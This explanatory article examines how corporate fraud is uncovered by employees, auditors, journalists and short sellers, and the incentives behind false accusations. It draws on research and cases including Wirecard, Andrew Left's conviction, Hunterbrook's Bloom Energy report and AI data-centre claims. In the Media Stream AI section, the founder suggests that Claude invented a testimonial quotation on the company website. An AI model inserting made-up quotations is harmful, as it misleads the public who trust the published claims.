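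The employees needed some encouragement to come forward, because 82% of those who gave their names said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had lost responsibilities as a result. This figure may understate the risk, since employees who expected worse treatment would have kept quiet.

Auditors have good access too, but they risk losing a client. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud (eight of 16) lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% of those whose clients' frauds came to light in some other way. The sample is small, and some of the eight may have exposed the fraud by resigning, in which case losing the client was not a punishment. But auditors can evidently do better, since their share of detections rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud.

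### How often journalists get there first

Miller (2006), in *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, took 263 accounting frauds that the SEC had announced between 1987 and 2002 and searched nearly 8,000 publications for earlier allegations. The press had been first in 75 cases, or 29%, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007).

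Most of those articles repeated what an analyst, an auditor or a lawsuit had already alleged. In just over 10% of the 263 cases, reporters had developed substantial new information themselves, mainly from non-public sources. Share prices fell 12.6% on average when an article contained new information and hardly moved when it did not. Wirecard's 13% fall on the day of the first Singapore story was therefore about normal for an original investigation.

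Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the *San Francisco Chronicle*, wrote five of the 75 articles, and no other reporter wrote more than one. Greenberg once saw an advertisement for specialised computer equipment at liquidation prices and rang the number. The seller was a Silicon Valley company that was quietly closing a line of business while telling investors that all was well.

Small trade publications also found some frauds. They accounted for seven of Miller's 75 articles and four of the 20 media cases in the other study, where they included *Cancer Letter* and *Inside Radio*. A reporter who covers one industry all year probably has a smaller version of an employee's advantage, because both come across evidence during their ordinary work.

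Miller's 29% may be too high for accounting frauds in general, because the sample contains only companies that the SEC pursued. An SEC official once said that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press. Frauds that the press had reported were therefore more likely than others to enter the sample.

### Short sellers usually arrive early

Most short sellers never publish anything, so a search of newspapers would miss them. *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (Karpoff and Lou, 2010) instead compared short interest in companies that had misrepresented their accounts with the level normally expected for such companies. Short interest rose steadily relative to that level over the 19 months before the public found out, and rose most where the misconduct was severe.

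Short sellers as a group therefore seem to recognise many frauds long before they become public. Karpoff and Lou also found that frauds with more short selling came to light sooner. Short sellers may have sped up their exposure by passing tips to reporters or by pushing down the price until other investors asked why. But a clumsy fraud would attract short sellers and also be exposed quickly without their help, and a study of past trades cannot fully separate these two explanations.

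Some short sellers publish their accusations. *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (2026) found that when hedge funds campaigned publicly against a company, its shares fell about 7% relative to their expected performance, and it found no evidence that the funds' statements were manipulative. Luckin's shares immediately fell 27%, almost four times as much. But a fall in price measures how many investors an accusation persuaded, and investors can be wrong, as they were when Luckin's shares recovered two weeks later.

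### What studies of known frauds leave out

These studies cover only frauds that somebody discovered, which makes it hard to judge how good any group is at finding them. Employees raised the alarm in 26 of the 216 American cases, more often than any other outside check on management. But all 216 companies had employees, and in 190 of them someone else raised the alarm first. Nobody knows how many of the companies short sellers examined. Their 22 successes would be an excellent record if they studied only a few dozen, but a poor one if they studied all 216.

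Frauds that a board stopped early or that someone abandoned for fear of an auditor are also missing, as are false alarms. A short seller who accused ten honest companies for every dishonest one would look as good in a list of frauds as one who was always right. To judge accuracy, a researcher would have to start from the accusations and check how each turned out.

The biggest gap in these studies is the frauds that nobody found. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated their number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed American companies. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check everything. Journalists, short sellers and the clients' own directors were also suspicious of these companies.

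The method compares these companies with the clients of other auditors over the same two years. It rests on two assumptions: that fraud had been equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. Then:

share of frauds normally found = rate of discovery at other companies ÷ rate of discovery at Andersen's former clients

There were 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. The researchers counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny could not have discouraged anyone from starting them. Their published ratio and totals imply that auditors helped expose frauds at seven of the former Andersen clients and 14 of the others:

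(14 ÷ 2,404) ÷ (7 ÷ 353) ≈ 0.29

On this measure, only 29% of frauds would normally come to light. Seven cases are weak evidence, but corrections of published accounts were more numerous and gave a similar result. In all, 51 former Andersen clients and 117 other companies had to correct their accounts for reasons other than clerical errors, which gives a ratio of 0.34. The two measures combined give an estimate that one in three frauds comes to light, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

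In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a fraud that later led to a shareholder lawsuit. If that is only a third of the total, the true figure is:

3.4% ÷ 0.33 ≈ 10%

So about one large listed company in ten would be committing securities fraud at any time. This calculation mixes evidence from lawsuits (the 3.4%) and accounting problems (the 0.33). Using lawsuits alone, the researchers got a ratio of 0.47, which would put the total at about 7%. They preferred 0.33 because lawsuits also cover misconduct, such as secret price-fixing, that even a very suspicious auditor would probably miss. If the extra scrutiny did miss such cases, 0.47 is too high.

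### Was Andersen just a bad auditor?

If fraud had been one and a half times as common among Andersen's clients as among other companies to begin with, the share of frauds normally found would be 0.33 × 1.5, or about half instead of a third. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of fraud in the years before Enron and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Four of the measures counted only misconduct that had come to light, so a lax auditor could have made its clients look more honest than they were. The other four used statistical models to find suspicious patterns in published accounts, and on these Andersen's clients looked no worse and in some comparisons slightly better.

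The groups also did not differ significantly in 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had presumably faded. That makes it less likely that Andersen simply had clients in dishonest industries.

A new auditor might also correct its predecessor's accounts too eagerly. Accounting involves judgement, and after Enron it was safe to blame Andersen and risky to defend its decisions, so some of the corrections may have reflected disagreements rather than hidden misconduct. On the other hand, the extra scrutiny surely missed some frauds, which by itself would mean that even fewer than a third normally come to light.

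If the estimate is roughly right, no group in the table above found more than a few per cent of all the frauds at large American companies. Employees uncovered 26 frauds, which were 12% of the known frauds and would be about 4% of the total. Short sellers would have uncovered about 3% of the total.

The Andersen study also suggests why frauds stay hidden. The new auditors had much the same right to see these companies' records as Andersen, but the scandal had made them suspicious. At Wirecard, by contrast, EY had settled for letters from a trustee.

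### An experiment with short selling

The best way to find out whether short sellers expose or deter fraud would be to make it easier to short the shares of some companies, chosen at random, and compare those companies with the rest. The SEC did something like this in its Regulation SHO pilot. Between May 2005 and July 2007, it lifted a restriction on short selling for a third of the companies in the Russell 3000, an index of American shares. The restriction, known on the New York Stock Exchange as the uptick rule, in effect stopped investors from selling a share short at a price below the last trade.

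Fang, Huang and Karpoff (2016), in *Short Selling and Earnings Management*, reported that the pilot made managers more honest. They looked at discretionary accruals, the part of a company's profit that depends on managers' estimates rather than cash received. For example, a company can raise its profit by assuming that nearly all its customers will pay their bills. These accruals fell at the pilot companies and returned to their old level when the pilot ended. Pilot companies were also more likely to be caught for frauds that had begun before the pilot. This would be evidence that studies of past cases cannot provide, because chance, not the companies' own conduct, decided which of them faced easier short selling.

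Black, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, doubted that the pilot could have had such effects, because the uptick rule hardly hindered anyone betting against a fraud. Such an investor builds a position gradually and holds it for a long time, so a short delay to each sale makes little difference. By 2005 the smallest possible price movement had shrunk from 12.5 cents to one cent, which made the rule easier to satisfy, and some exchanges did not apply it at all.

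Black and his co-authors found no sign that short interest rose at the pilot companies or that their share prices fell. They also found little evidence that managers changed their behaviour out of fear. They could not find any managers who had opposed the short-selling pilot, whereas managers had protested to Congress when American accounting authorities proposed in 1993 that companies count employees' stock options as an expense.

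They then retested four prominent papers on the pilot, including the one by Fang and colleagues. They fixed their sample and calculations before looking at the outcomes, to avoid choosing methods that favoured a particular answer. None of the 23 outcomes they tested showed a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction. Fang and colleagues replied to an early draft and released their data and code on accruals. Black's team could reproduce the published result with these, but it depended on particular choices about the sample and the statistical model. The *Management Science* version (Black, Desai and colleagues, 2023, *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*) is slightly milder and finds "minimal support" for the claimed effects instead of none.

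A further problem is that so many researchers used the same experiment. More than 60 papers reported that the pilot had affected something, from investment to workplace safety. A result usually counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. Suppose the pilot had no effect on anything and researchers ran 60 independent tests. The chance of at least one apparently significant result would be:

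1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Researchers who find no effect often don't publish, so the real number of tests was surely higher. Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues corrected for multiple testing in *Reusing Natural Experiments* (2022) and found that many published results on the pilot were no longer significant.

*Potential Pilot Problems* (2019) found that when the SEC abolished the rule for every company in 2007, short sellers became more aggressive even in shares that had already been exempt. The change seems to have spilled over from one group to the other. A similar spillover during the pilot would have made the two groups look too much alike, which is a good reason not to treat the pilot as proof that easier short selling has no effect. But it does not restore confidence in the finding of Fang and colleagues, whose evidence was a difference between the groups.

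The claim that the pilot reduced accounting manipulation therefore looks weak. The finding about older frauds is also doubtful, because it is hard to see how short sellers could have exposed more of them without increasing their bets. However, the pilot was a poor test of whether an investigation like the one at Luckin works. Lifting the uptick rule did not make research cheaper or shares easier to borrow, and it was a far smaller change than BaFin's ban on all new short positions in Wirecard.

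### When newspapers close or choose a target

Newspaper closures provide a rougher test of journalism's effect on corporate misconduct. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that after a local paper shut down, violations at listed companies' nearby plants and offices rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15%.

Heese and his co-authors tested whether local economic trouble could have caused both the newspaper closures and the rise in violations, and concluded that local economic conditions did not explain the rise. Their data came from violations that authorities had penalised, so if reporters had been helping the authorities to find them, the recorded number should have fallen after a paper closed. It rose, so companies had probably behaved better while a reporter was nearby. But a local paper may be much better at discouraging companies from breaking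 pollution or safety rules than from inventing customers in Dubai.

A scandal over stock options shows that journalists can also affect who faces legal action. An option lets a manager buy shares at the price on the day the company grants it. Some companies secretly backdated options to a day when the price had been lower, which made them more valuable. Statisticians can estimate how likely a company is to have done this from the pattern of its grant dates. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Does Media Coverage Cause Meritorious Shareholder Litigation?* (2021) compares companies the *Wall Street Journal* had named with others that had similarly suspicious dates but that it had not named. Shareholders were less likely to sue the companies the newspaper had left out.

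This design avoids part of the selection problem because it includes companies that seemed just as guilty but escaped attention. It also suggests that lists of known frauds tend to overstate the press's role in uncovering fraud, because a newspaper article can bring a case to court, and so into a researcher's sample, while an equally dishonest company that no reporter wrote about is left out.

### How much credit do short sellers deserve?

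The study of 216 American cases initially credited short sellers with only 3.5% of detections, which seems to conflict with Karpoff and Lou's finding that they bet against fraudulent companies more than a year before the fraud became public. The simplest explanation is that most of them did not go public with their suspicions. A short seller who tips off a reporter, as happened with Wirecard, does not show up in the newspaper archive.

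The adjusted figure of 14.5% was meant to correct for this, but it may still miss patient short sellers. The rule gave them credit only if average short interest in the last three months was more than three standard deviations above its level in the previous year. Suppose short interest climbs steadily by one unit a month for 15 months. It averages 6.5 over the first 12 months, with a standard deviation of about 3.6, and 14 over the last three:

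(14 − 6.5) ÷ 3.6 ≈ 2.1 standard deviations

The steady rise that Karpoff and Lou describe would therefore fail the test. But that rise is an average, and short interest in individual companies may well have jumped suddenly, so it does not show how many cases the test missed. The test could also count too many cases, since investors who had only heard a rumour might rush to sell short in the last few weeks.

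In the original count, journalists and short sellers together uncovered about as many frauds as auditors and the SEC, 27 compared with 26. In the adjusted count, the total for journalists and short sellers rises to 42, while the total for auditors and the SEC stays at 26. Both counts end in 2004, before public campaigns by short sellers became common, so neither reliably shows what share of frauds short sellers uncover today.

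The evidence is more consistent about what makes people find fraud. Auditors found more of it after Enron frightened them, and newspaper articles led lawyers to pursue some companies while ignoring others that looked just as guilty. Making it slightly easier to sell shares short had no clear effect. Short sellers could already profit from a fraud, but they still needed a reason to suspect a particular company and a way to find the evidence.

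## When exposing a company pays, and when lying about it pays

Before paying for an investigation, a short seller has to work out whether the bet is likely to cover the cost:

expected profit = (chance of a fall × gain from it) − (chance of a rise × loss from it) − borrowing fee − research and legal costs

Suppose a fund sells short $50 million of shares in a company it believes is a fraud. Borrowing the shares for a year costs 5%, or $2.5 million, and the research costs $3 million. If the evidence convinces the market within the year, the shares fall 40% and the fund makes $20 million. If it doesn't, they rise 20% and the fund loses $10 million. With a 50% chance of convincing the market, the average result in millions is:

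(0.5 × 20) − (0.5 × 10) − 2.5 − 3 = −0.5

With a 70% chance it is:

(0.7 × 20) − (0.3 × 10) − 2.5 − 3 = 5.5

The fund breaks even if there is about a 52% chance that other investors will believe the evidence in time. Even a fund that was certain of the fraud would expect to lose money if it thought there was only a 50% chance of that.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point a long way:

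| Change to the example | Chance of convincing the market needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| The fund can borrow only $10 million of shares | 92% |
| The fund can borrow $200 million of shares | 44% |
| The company sues, which costs the fund another $5 million | 68% |
| The fund has to wait three years for the result | 68% |
| The price doubles if the market is not convinced | 79% |

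Research costs about the same however large the bet, so a fund needs to be almost certain before it investigates a small company. This fits Dyck and colleagues' finding that people without inside information were at less of a disadvantage in big cases. A lawsuit can also discourage an investigation even if the company doesn't win, because the fund has to pay its lawyers either way.

### Right, but too early

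The last two rows show what happened to people who bet against Wirecard. The share price more than doubled in 2017 alone, which would have given the fund in the example a paper loss of over $50 million. Shleifer and Vishny explained in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) why even a fund that is right may not survive such a loss. Arbitrage here means trading against a price that is wrong. These traders mostly manage other people's money, and their clients can't easily tell a manager who is early from one who is mistaken, so the clients judge by results and withdraw their money after a loss.

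A fund that bets against a fraudulent company can have the least money to bet with when the shares are most overpriced. Suppose it has $100 million from clients and has sold short $50 million of shares. If the shares rise 40%, it loses $20 million, and worried clients take out half of what is left. The manager must then buy back shares to reduce the bet, even though a short sale at the new price would earn more if the fraud came to light. Buying them back pushes the price up further.

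Short sellers can get round this by publishing their evidence. In *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (2016), Ljungqvist and Qian found that small short sellers with too little money to push down an overvalued share by themselves could profit by revealing credible evidence, which persuaded the shareholders to sell. In the example, good evidence raises the chance of a fall and shortens the wait. It works only if readers believe it, so short sellers have a financial reason to collect evidence that strangers can check.

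### What a newspaper has at stake

A newspaper can't make an investigation profitable by placing a bigger bet. It pays reporters for months, and lawyers before and after publication. Most of the return is indirect, in the form of subscribers, prizes, and sources who bring it the next story. Rivals can repeat its findings within minutes. Exposing a fraud ten times the size may bring in more readers, but it would hardly bring in ten times the income.

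The legal risk depends heavily on the country. In England, a newspaper sued for libel generally has to prove that the story was true or that publishing it was in the public interest. In the United States, a public figure who sues has to show that the journalist knew the story was false or seriously doubted it. Even a successful defense can be expensive, and the company can add to the burden by attacking the reporters themselves, as Wirecard did.

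A false story would also damage the credibility of everything else the newspaper publishes, because it all appears under the same name. That gives editors a reason not to publish many suspicions that are true.

### When a false report pays

The same formula shows that short sellers can also profit by lying. Suppose someone with the same $50 million position does no research and publishes an alarming false claim. If the shares fall 10% and the short seller buys them back that afternoon, the profit is $5 million, minus a borrowing fee of about $7,000 for the day. The honest investigation with a 70% chance of success would earn only slightly more on average, could take a year, and could lose $15.5 million.

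Reputation ought to prevent this, since investors should stop listening to an author who has misled them. But an author who uses a pseudonym can drop it and start again under a new one. *Short and Distort* (Mitts, 2020) examined 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies between 2010 and 2017. Share prices tended to fall after the attacks and then rebound sharply. Mitts, a law professor at Columbia, estimated the resulting mispricing at more than $20.1 billion and thought the attackers were probably trading on it.

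The articles appeared on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish their views on shares. According to The Japan Times (2022), Mitts found unusual trading in options before the articles came out. An option to sell a share at a fixed price is a cheap way to bet on a sudden fall. In his own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Short and Distort* (2018), Mitts describes a wider set of 2,900 critical articles, in which he matched pseudonymous attacks with similar ones published under real names. In an earlier manuscript, *Short and Distort* (2018), he also compared writing styles and concluded that authors switched to new identities once the market stopped believing the old ones.

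Critics replied that most of the writers weren't short sellers. They also said that companies' results announcements, not the articles, had caused the fall and rebound, and that the pattern depended on which sizes of company Mitts included. The point about results is serious because people often write about a company when it reports. Comparing the attacks with similar real-name articles should remove some of that effect, but only if both kinds of writer publish at the same times. The total also sounds more alarming than it is, since it averages about $11.7 million for each of the 1,720 attacks, or 0.6% of the value of a $2 billion company.

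A rebound doesn't prove that an accusation was false, since Luckin's shares also recovered for a time after the accurate customer count. Mitts's evidence therefore shows that some pseudonymous authors probably manipulate prices, but it is less useful for identifying which ones.

In 2018 shares in Farmland Partners, an American owner of farmland, fell steeply after a pseudonymous article on Seeking Alpha questioned its solvency. The author, Quinton Mathews, conceded in a 2021 settlement that the article contained false allegations, and agreed to pay the company more than he had earned from it. To deter lying, a penalty must be larger than the profit, and larger still if most liars escape. If only one in five liars has to pay, the penalty must exceed five times the profit.

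The Japan Times reported that Mitts had contacted Farmland Partners within weeks of the article. That is some reason to check his work for bias too, though he said he wanted to be objective and that markets needed short sellers.

### The conviction of Andrew Left

Andrew Left used his real name and appeared regularly on television. His firm, Citron Research, had a following because it had often been right, though it was wrong about Luckin, which it backed in January 2020. *The Wall Street Journal* checked 111 of Citron's negative reports from 2001 to 2014 and found that in 90 cases the share price was lower a year later. The average fall was 42%.

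Such a record makes a warning more believable, but it also makes a dishonest recommendation more profitable. On 1 June 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted Left of a securities fraud scheme and 12 further counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him on four other counts. *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, reports that he made at least $21 million in profit between March 2018 and October 2023. Prosecutors showed that he publicly recommended trades and then quickly did the opposite.

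In one example, Left bet that a share would rise. In November 2018 he asked a portfolio manager, "Do you want to make some fast money", and suggested assembling a case for buying Nvidia, the chip maker. He bought options that would expire three days later, then announced that Citron was buying, with the share at about $143.64. "We see $165 before we see $120," he wrote. Less than two hours later, with the share at $150 to $151, about a third of the way to $165, he had sold everything he had bought before the announcement and made at least $960,000.

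Prosecutors based their case on Left's trading, not on his research being false. The law firm Fenwick called it the first successful criminal case of this kind against an activist short seller, and noted that some of the companies he criticised later came under investigation for fraud. The dispute was largely over Left's statement to readers that he *may* trade at any time. Prosecutors argued that he should have said he *would*, because he already planned to.

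Carson Block of Muddy Waters, which published the Luckin research, objects that the judge applied a rule about half-truths that was meant for companies selling shares to the public. His firm's reports used to say it intended to start closing "a substantial majority" of its position on publication. They now add "possibly all", according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. Another short seller, Kerrisdale Capital, tells readers to assume it has sold many shares just before publishing and will buy many back just after.

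In Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*, Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, said the verdict would scare short sellers into silence. Short sellers do have honest reasons to close a position quickly. When Luckin's share price recovered in February 2020, keeping the whole bet open until the company confessed would have been expensive. But the new disclosures let short sellers keep trading this way, and they cost almost nothing to print. The more immediate harm may come from clients. Institutional Investor reported that some were waiting for the result of an appeal before deciding whether to keep investing in activist short sellers.

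The court set Left's sentencing for 31 August 2026, and he told Semafor that he would appeal, calling the case a matter of free speech. He also asked for a mistrial because jurors filled in an outdated form and found him guilty of lying to a federal agent, a charge that was not part of the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026). The judge had thrown out that charge because it belonged in a Florida court, as Clough (2026) reported in *Citron Founder Slips False Statement Charge In Calif. Case*.

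An earlier case against Left is more troubling for honest critics. In 2012 he published a report alleging that Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, was insolvent. In 2016 a Hong Kong tribunal found parts of the report false or misleading, banned him from trading there for five years and ordered him to repay his profits. His last appeal failed in 2020. The next year Evergrande warned that it might not be able to pay its debts. The warning doesn't prove that Evergrande was insolvent in 2012, but a short seller could reasonably conclude from the case that correctly predicting a company's trouble is no defence if details in the report are wrong.

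### Hindenburg's small share of the gains

In January 2025 Nate Anderson closed Hindenburg Research, then probably the best-known activist short seller. He said the work had been intense and all-consuming, and that no particular threat had made him stop. He closed it six months after prosecutors charged Left, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection.

Short sellers can also earn little from a report even when the target's shares fall sharply. After Hindenburg accused the Indian conglomerate Adani of fraud in January 2023, the group's companies lost more than $100 billion in market value. Adani denied the allegations, and India's market regulator dismissed some of them in 2025. Hindenburg said in 2024 that the bet had brought in about $4.1 million through an arrangement with an outside investor and $31,000 from its own position. After paying for lawyers and two years of research,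 it thought it might do slightly better than break even.

Its revenue was therefore about 0.004% of the fall in value. If an accusation is true, nearly all of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have overpaid for the shares, and they pay the investigator nothing. So profit alone will support fewer honest investigations than investors as a whole would want.

### A newsroom that shares its findings with a fund

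Hunterbrook, which launched in 2024, tries to solve both the newspaper's problem and the short seller's. Its newsroom, Hunterbrook Media, investigates companies and publishes the results for free. An affiliated fund, Hunterbrook Capital, trades on the findings before they are published. This gives reporters a source of income that grows with the importance of a story, at least when it is about a listed company. It also gives their employer a reason to prefer stories that move share prices.

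In July 2026, *Bloom's Big Lie*, by Daldrup, Patel and colleagues, accused Bloom Energy of misleading investors. Bloom makes fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, and sells them as a quick source of power for AI data centres. Its shares had risen about 2,000% in two years. The article opened by disclosing that the fund had bet against the shares.

The clearest allegation concerned scandium, a metal that Bloom's cells need. KR Sridhar, Bloom's chief executive, had repeatedly told investors that the company had no supply chain in China. The reporters found trade records of at least four direct shipments from a Chinese producer to Bloom's Delaware plant between August 2023 and May 2024. A sales representative for that producer told them it was Bloom's largest scandium supplier, and three Chinese scandium suppliers appeared on a wall of logos at Bloom's conference in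 May 2026. The shipping records are better evidence than the statement of the sales representative, who might have been boasting, but the direct shipments they show are two years old. The claim that the trade continued through other countries requires more inference.

Daldrup and colleagues also argued that a shortage of scandium oxide would keep Bloom from growing as fast as investors expected. They estimated that making 5 gigawatts of cells a year and replacing old ones would take 220 tons, bringing world demand to about 310 tons against a supply of 240. This prediction depends heavily on how fast Bloom's cells wear out. Daldrup and colleagues calculated that 25 gigawatts would take about 620 tons, or roughly 25 tons per gigawatt. At that rate, 5 gigawatts of new cells need only 124 tons, and the other 96 are presumably for replacements. Without replacements, world demand would be 214 tons,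 which is less than the supply.

Their accounting allegations came mostly from Bloom's own filings. Joint ventures that Bloom partly owned with the investment firm Brookfield supplied $574 million of Bloom's $778 million revenue in the last quarter of 2025. Bloom also advertised a backlog of orders worth about $20 billion, while the comparable figure that its auditor reviews was $492.6 million. The larger figure includes years of servicing that customers aren't obliged to buy, which explains part of the gap but doesn't make the $20 billion any more certain. Selling to a joint venture can be legitimate, but it shows that a financier wants the product, not that anyone will use it.

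Bloom did not answer the reporters' questions. The day before publication, its chief operating officer posted an article saying that no single country could determine Bloom's destiny and that its supply chain could support up to 25 gigawatts a year. He gave no calculation to support that figure. Afterwards Bloom told the SEC that it "categorically rejects" the claims about its financial results and accounting. Luckin also used the word "categorically" in February 2020, but an honest company might well use it too. No court or regulator has confirmed Hunterbrook's allegations.

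### Checks that do not depend on trust

Later that month, Patel's *Do Bloom's Fuel Cells Work as Claimed?* examined how well the cells last. He used meter readings and fuel records that governments and utilities had published in the United States and South Korea. Bloom has typically guaranteed that its cells will convert at least 46.9% of the energy in the gas into electricity. In New York, all 37 systems on record fell below that level, half of them within 20 months. Bloom has told investors to expect about five years between replacements.

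Hindenburg had used some of the same data against Bloom in 2019, and Bloom had replied that the New York figures were misleading. It argued that some meters started up to 538 days late and missed a system's best months, that extra equipment at some sites used power, and that the fair measure was average efficiency since installation. Patel made adjustments generous to Bloom for the late meters and the extra equipment, and 30 of the 37 systems still fell below the line within about four years. Rerunning a calculation on the target's assumptions is one of the most useful things a source with a stake in the outcome can do, because it shows how much of the accusation still holds.

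Bloom did much better on the measure it prefers, with 82 of 126 American plants still above the guaranteed level. Patel objects that new parts can keep an average high while the old ones wear out quickly. That would matter more to Bloom's shareholders, who pay for replacements under its service contracts, than to a customer whose electricity keeps flowing.

One of Patel's figures sounds worse than it is. In California, 105 of 231 projects had at least one month below 45.2%, the level at which a recent contract requires Bloom to repair or replace a system. But the typical project had about 60 months of readings. If a sound system had just a 1% chance of a bad month, and each month were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

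1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

The 105 projects are 45% of the total, so this count is consistent with a fleet that almost always works well. The evidence on output is much stronger. Bloom has typically guaranteed 95% of a system's rated power, and none of 234 Californian projects averaged that much over the period on record. But most of those readings end in 2023, and many of the New York systems were an older model, so they are weaker evidence about the cells Bloom now sells to data centres.

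Anyone can repeat these calculations, including investors who own Bloom's shares and want to prove Patel wrong, so published data is a better safeguard than a disclosed position. Readers of Hunterbrook's disclosure learned which way the fund had bet, but not how much it had staked or when it planned to get out, and a dishonest author could publish the same disclosure. Disclosure is still worth requiring, because readers who see it know to look for figures that the author had a reason to choose.

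The private parts of an investigation are harder to judge because a reader can't repeat, for example, a conversation with a salesperson in China. But Bloom could settle much of the argument by letting an independent accountant examine its scandium purchases in confidence. Luckin could have done the same with the footage from its shop cameras.

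## Claims about AI chips and data centres that outsiders have already tested

Patel could test Bloom's fuel cells because governments and utilities had published the meter readings. Nobody publishes a count of the chips in a data centre, so anyone who doubts a claim about computing power has to look for other evidence. In 2025 and 2026 journalists, short sellers and a data firm found some. Two of the companies they looked at, Media Stream AI and Fermi America, seemed to have built much less than they claimed. Nvidia's hardware existed, but there was a dispute over who was using it.

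### Ten thousand GPUs from Lenovo

Media Stream AI is a small British company run by Chris Kenna, who had worked in advertising and had never run a data centre. It offered what it called sovereign AI, meaning that British customers could use AI without sending their data abroad. Kenna said the company had bought 10,000 GPUs, worth hundreds of millions of pounds, from the computer maker Lenovo. The company claimed on its website that it had five data centres online and that they had opened in 2024, which was before the company was registered.

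In September 2025 Kenna presented plans for a £50 million data centre in Salford, next to Manchester. KPMG hosted the event in its offices, two Lenovo managers spoke, and a local MP posed for photographs. KPMG later said it had done no audit or accounting work for Media Stream AI, although Kenna had claimed that it did. A guest could easily have taken the presence of KPMG, Lenovo and the MP as a sign that somebody had checked the business, much as investors did when SoftBank backed Wirecard.

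Reporters from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ) and the Manchester Mill, a local news outlet, asked Lenovo about the chips. Lenovo replied that it had never sold Media Stream AI any GPUs or received any payment from it, according to TBIJ's *He says he’s built ‘sovereign AI’ data centres across the UK* (2026). Lenovo had accepted the company onto a programme that promotes AI, so it had some reason to play down the connection. But a false denial would have been risky, because Kenna could have disproved it with an invoice.

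He didn't produce one. He said he had signed three contracts, worth more than $1 billion, to give customers access to the chips. As evidence, he sent details of a non-binding agreement. The reporters got no answer when they asked for proof of committed funds.

The reporters also visited the Salford address, where they found an empty one-storey shop unit with a sign offering it for sale or rent. The council had never received a relevant planning application. Kenna had said that water from a nearby canal would cool the chips, but the trust that oversees the canal had not given anyone permission to use the water for cooling.

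Kenna replied that the site would open in two months and looked empty because contractors were building it elsewhere in portable units. A data centre expert told TBIJ that even portable units would have to be in place by then, since testing them takes weeks. Kenna also said he needed no planning permission because Salford would hold only 70 GPUs, 0.7% of the 10,000 he claimed to have bought.

He said most of the rest would go to Dundee, and he offered the reporters a tour. The Mill instead went there unannounced and found an unoccupied warehouse. Someone who worked nearby had heard, about ten days earlier, that the site was being leased as a data centre, so Kenna may have had a real plan for it. But a plan made in 2026 doesn't support a claim that the data centres had been running since 2024.

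The expert also put the cost of a project this size at £185 million to £300 million for construction and another £450 million for the GPUs and other equipment. Media Stream AI is unlikely to have bought that much hardware. It was less than two years old and had a handful of employees, and Kenna admitted that it had never paid two of its engineers.

The company itself provided part of the confirmation. Its website had quoted an unnamed food bank director praising vegetables grown with heat from the chips. Kenna suggested that Claude, the AI system that helped build the website, had probably added the quotation by mistake, and said, "I apologise for false advertising." The company removed the quotation and reworded many of its claimed achievements as targets. When TBIJ published its article on 11 April 2026, Kenna still said that Salford would open within two months.

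No short seller could have profited from this investigation, because Media Stream AI has no publicly traded shares. The reporters needed no leaked documents because Kenna had named his supplier and his addresses, which they checked.

### Fermi America's first phase

Fermi America raised $746 million when it listed its shares in October 2025. It planned to build a data centre near Amarillo, Texas, that it called the world's largest. Chief executive Toby Neugebauer's 28% stake was worth about $6 billion, so the company was valued at roughly $21 billion before it had earned any revenue. Fermi planned 11 gigawatts of power, later raised to 17 (one gigawatt is about what a city uses). It told investors that it expected to open the first million square feet by April 2026 and generate its first gigawatt by the end of that year.

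A forecast can be wrong without anyone having lied, but Fermi also made a claim about the present when it said on its website that the "initial phase of construction" was "already complete".

Michael Thomas, the founder of Cleanview, a company that tracks more than 850 planned American data centres, compared that claim with satellite images in *The World's Largest Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026). Workers began clearing the land in October 2025, but by April 2026 Fermi had not started its first building, and the site looked much as it had in February.

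Six months is early for any large construction project, so Thomas compared Fermi with other developers at the same stage. Crusoe, which is building a data centre for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, had finished the shell of its first building within six months and was putting the roof on a second. It opened its first 980,000 square feet after 15 months. Thomas chose well-financed projects, so Fermi might look less slow beside a typical rival. But Fermi had promised a million square feet within about six months of listing, which would have been far faster than Crusoe.

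Fermi had already offered an explanation in February, when a local newspaper reported rumours of layoffs. Neugebauer said the company had completed its first phase so quickly that it "paused construction temporarily" while it waited for an air pollution permit. A spokesperson said 100 construction workers were still on site. Fermi announced on 25 February that it had the permit, and posted a photograph with a caption saying the first phase was "almost complete".

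Apart from the difference between "complete" and "almost complete", the argument depends on what "phase" means. If Fermi meant clearing and preparing the ground, its statement might have been roughly true, and satellite images can't show what it meant. But an investor who expected a million square feet in April would probably have thought the first phase included a building.

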